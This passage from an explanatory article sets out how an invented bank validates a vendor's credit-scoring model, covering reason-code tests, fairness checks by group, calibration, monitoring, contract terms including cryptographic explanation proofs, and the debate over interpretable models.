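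**Direction.** Before testing, the bank wrote down which way it expected features to move the predicted risk, but only for features on which lenders broadly agree. Koklev (2025) was similarly selective in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, constraining boosted trees to the expected direction on 6 of 10 features in one credit data set and 4 of 20 in another, and leaving ambiguous features unconstrained. Income failed the bank's test because raising it by 20% increased the predicted risk for 9% of applicants, nearly all of whom wanted to borrow less than $2,000. An average would have hidden this, because a higher income lowered the predicted risk for most applicants.

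To save queries, the bank draws one new reference applicant for each combination of features. At a hypothetical price of one cent a call, the test costs $10,540. Two random lists of four from 30 features would share only 13% of their features on average. The bank also counts a reason as dependable only if it ranks in the top four in at least four of the five runs, a rule adapted from Hwang and colleagues. Of the 100 applicants, 93 have at least two dependable reasons.

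In the correction test, the bank replaces the factors named in the provider's codes with the values of a typical approved applicant, keeping related features consistent. This gets 264 of the 300 applicants approved. Replacing the same number of uncited features, chosen at random, gets 57 approved. The bank needs this comparison because almost any change might be enough to get an applicant whose probability is 20.5% approved.

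**Agreement.** When the provider's codes don't match the bank's estimates, the bank queries the model directly to find out which is wrong. In 17 of the 26 failed cases, the provider had returned "short time at address", but changing that feature barely moved the score. The provider found that it had attached the phrase to the wrong feature, and that the model was responding to the age of the oldest account. With the code corrected, 91 applicants pass. The other nine mismatches may arise because the provider and the bank used different comparison groups.

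**Groups.** Among 1,200 borrowers with less than two years of credit history, the model forecast 108 defaults and 150 occurred, a gap far too large to be chance. Among the other 8,800, it forecast 458 defaults and 450 occurred. A bank that checks many groups should expect some false alarms. With ten independent groups and this pass mark, there is about a 40% chance that at least one fails by luck. Some groups are also hard to check. US lenders are generally not allowed to ask about race or sex on ordinary consumer loan applications, so they would have to estimate each applicant's race and sex.

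Explanations can also work less well for some groups than for others. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) adds an opaque correction to a readable scorecard and counts how often the correction makes up a large part of the result. In East African survey data, this happened 32 percentage points more often for people with no more than primary education than for better educated people. The gap was 18 points between rural and urban people and almost zero between men and women. The model predicted who had a bank account, not who would default, so the gaps may differ in size for lending, but any bank can split its own tests by group in this way. At the invented bank, the average overlap was 0.83 for applicants with longer histories and 0.66 for the 12 with short ones. Twelve applicants were too few to be conclusive,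 so the bank spent another $5,270 testing 50 more and got 0.68, which is below the pass mark.

For comparison with the bought-in score, the bank trained a transparent model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, so staff can print and check every curve. It trained the model on four-fifths of the loans at a time and tested it on the rest. The transparent model had an AUC of 0.75, and the bought-in score had 0.78. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, and guessing gets 0.5. With 600 defaults, the gap of 0.03 is uncertain by perhaps 0.015 either way, so the bought-in score is probably better. A gap of 0.01 would have given the bank little reason to buy the score.

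The calls for the whole file cost about $16,000. Without the overlap test, they would cost less than $300, which even a small bank could afford.

### Faults that explanations can expose

A leaked outcome is a feature whose value depends on the event the model is supposed to predict. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) reduces a loan-default model with 42 features to a readable rule with seven. The rule predicts default when, among other things, the borrower has paid a lot of interest but little in total, and when the last payment was small and long ago. A lender knows none of this when someone applies. The paper is about simplification and does not describe the features as a leak, but a validator should reject such a model for approving loans.

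Suspiciously high accuracy is another warning sign. That model scored 0.886 on a measure of how well it identifies defaulters, where random guessing would score about 0.10. On data from the same lender, LendingClub, Schwartz and colleagues' models scored about 0.34, where guessing would score about 0.20. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but a gap this large needs an explanation.

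Explanations can also show that a model uses a protected trait. A fraud rule from Lumadjeng and colleagues includes the customer's sex. In the original equation, sex has a weight of only 0.01, compared with 0.56 for the number of customers who share an internet address. But Lumadjeng and colleagues also turned the equation into a checklist that flags a customer only if all four conditions hold. One condition is the customer's sex, so the checklist can never flag anyone of the other sex. A bank therefore has to test the version that makes its decisions, including any simplification or rounding applied after the model.

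Proxies are harder to recognise, because a feature's name may look harmless. Massachusetts alleged that Earnest's student-loan model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the default rate among former students of the applicant's college as a factor. Attributions can show that a model relies heavily on such a feature. To find out whether the feature acts as a proxy, the bank also has to compare its values between groups and check whether it predicts default within each group.

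A combination of features can have a reversed effect that is easy to miss. Schwartz and colleagues found that the combined effect of income and loan size in a transparent model made people with small loans and high incomes appear riskier than people with large loans and low incomes. The separate effects of income and loan size were in the expected direction and may have outweighed the combined one. Removing all the combined effects from the model reduced its accuracy very little.

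A provider can often fix a reversed effect by retraining the model with the direction of that effect constrained. Koklev measured how much this reduces performance on five data sets with three kinds of boosted trees. AUC fell by about 0.1% on LendingClub and 0.2% on Give Me Some Credit, the two largest sets, and by as much as 2.9% on a smaller set of Polish companies, where he had constrained 41 of 64 features. The predicted probabilities for the Polish companies also became clearly less accurate. If a provider refuses to retrain a model for a large consumer portfolio because accuracy would fall, it should therefore have to show the loss.

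### What only outcomes can show

An explanation can fully account for a predicted probability that is wrong. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 data sets of loan defaults. TabPFN-3, a network trained in advance on a large collection of tables, was the best at ranking borrowers. It reads a lender's past loans as examples and makes predictions without further training. But it forecast too few defaults in all 14 data sets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points, which would mean about 142 unexpected defaults on 10,000 loans. Shapley values would add up exactly to each of the low probabilities without showing that they were too low.

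How much this matters depends on how the bank uses the model. A bank that only ranks applicants can move its cut-off, but one that uses the model's probabilities to set interest rates or reserves must first correct those probabilities against actual defaults.

Two other questions also can't be answered without outcome data. Queries can show that an applicant would get a better score if she paid down her card, but not whether she would become more likely to repay. And if all 10,000 loans come from good years, neither the loans nor the explanations show how the score will perform in a recession.

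### Approve, limit, use as advice or reject

A bank shouldn't average the test results, because a good result on one test can't make up for some failures on another. For example, even very accurate forecasts don't make refusal letters lawful if the reason codes are wrong. The bank would do better to ask whether it can fix each fault or avoid using the model on the cases that fault affects.

Outright approval suits a model whose faults the provider has corrected and whose remaining errors are small everywhere the bank plans to use it. Approval with limits suits a fault that affects a group or a type of loan that the bank can identify in advance. The invented bank reaches this verdict. It approves the score for automatic decisions, with three limits:

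- Applicants with less than two years of history go to underwriters, who do not see the score. If the score counted towards a refusal, the letter would need reasons that the bank has found to be unreliable.
- Loans under $2,000 stay on the old scorecard until the provider corrects the effect of income.
- New lending based on the score stops at $50 million until the bank has reviewed the first year's results.

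The first limit may make people with short histories wait longer for a decision, so the bank tracks how long they wait and how many of them it approves.

If a score ranks borrowers well but the reasons given for it are unreliable, a bank can use it purely as advice to underwriters, provided they have evidence of their own, such as payslips and bank statements. This is a weak safeguard if the underwriters nearly always follow the score. The bank can check by recording each underwriter's provisional decision before showing her the score. If she then changes most of the decisions that conflict with it, the score in effect determines the outcome. The bank still needs to give accurate reasons for any refusal to which the score contributed.

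A bank should reject a model when a fault affects the whole model or when the bank cannot find out how much of it is affected. The clearest case is a leaked outcome. The bank should also not use a score to refuse applicants automatically if the score depends on data that the provider won't name, because the bank then can't write a letter that correctly explains the refusal.

### Monitoring, new versions and a fallback

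Approval covers only the version the bank tested. Baesens and colleagues point out that new parameters, software or data preparation can change a model's predictions even if nobody redevelops the model in the usual sense. The predictions of a model like TabPFN-3 also depend on which past loans it receives as examples, so a bank that uses one should record those examples along with the version number.

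The invented bank's contract requires 60 days' notice of a new version of the model, during which both versions run. The bank sends its 10,000 past applications to each, at a cost of $200, and counts the decisions that differ. If more than 1% do, it repeats the tests of direction, correction and agreement before switching. The contract allows faster changes for security faults and serious errors, but in those cases the bank may send applications to underwriters until it has finished testing. These thresholds are also illustrations.

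Loan outcomes take longer to reveal a problem than changes in the refusal rate or in the mix of reason codes, which can appear within days. Suppose the bank makes 500 loans a month and expects 30 of them to default. If 38 default, that could easily be chance. If 38 default from each of six months' loans, the total is 228 instead of 180, which is very unlikely to be chance. So the bank needs about half a year of lending, plus the time the loans take to go bad, to detect that the model understates risk by about a fifth. Missed payments in the first three months give an earlier but less certain warning.

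The bank also needs a fallback in case it has to switch the score off. The transparent model from the comparison is a natural choice, since the bank owns it and has already measured its accuracy. It needs its own cut-off and reason codes prepared in advance, because a probability of 20% from one model may not mean the same as 20% from another. The bank runs it alongside the bought-in score every month to catch problems, such as a stopped data feed, before the fallback is needed.

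### What to ask the provider for

A bank has most influence before it signs. Baesens and colleagues warn that relying on an outside model or interface can create switching costs and uncertainty about future access, prices and updates. The contract should therefore cover how the bank can leave, as well as what it may inspect:

| Request | What it lets the bank do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
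| Test environment | Vary every feature without touching customers' records | Whether live customers get the same model |
| Documentation | Check the training data's dates and sources, the definition of default and the table of reason codes | Whether the statements are true |
| Independent validation report | Learn how the model performs in general and where it fails | How it performs on the bank's own customers |
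| Stored inputs and versions | Recreate an old decision after an update or a complaint | Whether the decision was a good one |
| On-site review | Inspect code and data without taking a copy | What the provider changes afterwards |
| Cryptographic proof | Confirm that an explanation came from a particular model | Whether the model is sound |

Baesens and colleagues think a central body could produce some of the evidence about widely used models, such as their stability and known weaknesses, and many banks could reuse it. For a small bank, stored inputs and model versions may be the most valuable item on the list. They cost the provider little, and without them nobody can investigate a complaint about last year's model.

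A provider could supply misleading explanations, and most of the requests in the table protect against this only indirectly. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to protect against it more directly. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from the model's parameters. The string doesn't reveal the parameters, but the provider can't later match it to different ones. For each application, the provider then returns a decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing the parameters, that the decision and the explanation both came from the committed model by the agreed method.

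LIME depends on randomly altered applicants, so a provider that chose them could influence the result. Yadav and colleagues prevent this by having each side contribute a secret or random number, from which the software generates the altered applicants. They also reduce the computation by proving that the fitted line is close to the best possible one, instead of repeating the fitting procedure inside the proof.

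With 300 altered applicants, producing a proof for a neural network took at most about a minute and a half on a server with 64 processors, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. That is fast enough for a refusal letter but far too slow for approving a card payment. The neural networks tested had only two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had only five or six trees, whereas a commercial credit model may have several hundred trees. Yadav and colleagues did not test boosted trees.

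The proof also covers little of the validation file. It would have confirmed that the invented provider's explanation came from the right model, but not that the model treats income sensibly or forecasts defaults correctly. Such proofs would be most useful to a bank that already trusted the model and worried mainly that the provider might replace it without notice. For now, the bank can reduce that worry more cheaply by resending live cases to the test service.

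### Should the bank insist on an interpretable model?

Many of these tests would be unnecessary if the bank could read the model. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued since 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025), she gives a reason to expect that doing so would lose little accuracy.

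She argues that no model can predict default perfectly, because two borrowers with identical files can behave differently if one loses her job and the other doesn't. When outcomes are this noisy, many models predict about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. If there are many good models, and simple models can closely imitate complicated ones, then some of the good models are probably simple. Equally accurate models can refuse an applicant for different reasons, but having many of them also lets a lender choose one that people can read.

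Rudin adds that readable models can end up more accurate, because experts notice mistakes in them. When her team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York, complicated methods did no better than logistic regression, the method behind many scorecards. The power company's engineers could understand the logistic model, and their comments helped the team correct the data.

The usual reply is that complex models predict better, and on average they do beat logistic regression. The table gives AUC on credit data from recent papers:

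| Study | Data | Logistic regression | More flexible but readable, at least in part | Complex model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and colleagues, 2025 | LendingClub | 0.665 | 0.674 (one curve per feature) | 0.669 (boosted trees) |
| Baesens and colleagues, 2026 | Average of 14 data sets | 0.715 | – | 0.750 (boosted trees), 0.764 (TabPFN-3) |
| Kanziga and colleagues, 2026 | Taiwanese credit cards | 0.719 | 0.776 (scorecard plus correction) | 0.775 (boosted trees) |

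The 0.035 gap between logistic regression and boosted trees in the comparison by Baesens and colleagues means that the better model correctly ranks 35 more of every 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one borrower who repaid. That can be worth a lot to a large lender. Alonso and Carbó, cited by Schwartz and colleagues, estimated that machine learning could reduce a bank's required capital by 12.4% to 17%. Better ranking can also help applicants, because a lender can approve more people without accepting more defaults.

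The gap can be much wider for companies. In *Evolutionary Rule Extraction from Corporate Default Prediction Models* (2026), only about 1.4% of firms defaulted, and logistic regression identified them barely better than chance, while boosted trees did clearly better. But more complex models don't always do better when defaults are rare. When Baesens and colleagues removed defaults from their data until only 0.25% of loans were defaults, boosted trees fell to 0.683, slightly below logistic regression at 0.689. TabPFN-3 stayed ahead at 0.718.

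These results are weaker evidence against Rudin than they look, because she also thinks plain linear models are often too simple. Her alternatives include short decision trees and models with one curve per feature. Baesens and colleagues did not test a model with one curve per feature. Schwartz and colleagues tested one that slightly beat boosted trees, although they had not tuned their models extensively. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025), interpretable models were about as accurate as random forests and boosted trees on three credit data sets, the largest with 10,459 people. The scorecard with a correction is a less convincing example of readability, because its readable part accounted for at least 90% of the result for only 6.3% of the Taiwanese borrowers.

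Simplifying a model too far can still make it much worse at picking out defaulters. For the Taiwanese data, Lumadjeng and colleagues found that cutting the number of features by about half barely changed the model's score on this task (0.377 instead of 0.380), but turning each remaining feature into a yes-or-no condition with points reduced it to 0.303. They split every feature at its median, and a real scorecard with several carefully chosen bands would probably reduce the score less. Readability also depends on the reader. In their survey, 14 people who worked in finance or risk mostly preferred a rule in words, while 20 AI researchers mostly preferred points or a checklist.

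A provider may refuse to disclose even an interpretable model. As a compromise, it could keep the model private but return an exact explanation of each decision, which is possible when the model is a set of readable rules. The bank could then show a refused applicant the rule that led to the refusal, but it would still have to test the rules it had not seen.

For consumer credit, the evidence supports making an interpretable model the default and asking the provider to justify anything more complicated using the bank's own loans. A fixed ban on complex models would be harder to defend. The invented bank found that the complex model led by 0.03, and a ban would have stopped the bank from using that model even for the customers on whom it worked well. With an interpretable model, though, the bank would not need to spend $15,810 estimating the reasons for its scores, because staff could print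 the model.

### What banks say they do

Banks rarely publish their validation files, so most evidence about practice comes from surveys and industry events. Schwartz and colleagues cite a November 2024 European Banking Authority report in which 54% of European banks said they used AI to score credit or assess creditworthiness. They add that banks still mostly use logistic regression and similar models to estimate default probabilities.

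In ProSight's *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook*, Will Kutteh, who runs a model validation consortium for the industry association, says US banks seem to be adjusting their existing programmes since the new model risk guidance, rather than rebuilding them. He expects changes to policy wording, lists of models, validation methods and governance. At the same webinar, the model risk specialist Kevin Oden told banks that "the framework gives you flexibility, not a pass". He considered it defensible to use outside validators if they have the expertise and authority to challenge a model's owners and developers, and he advised banks to create a process for assessing AI in the products they buy. This advice doesn't show how many banks test their providers' reason codes.
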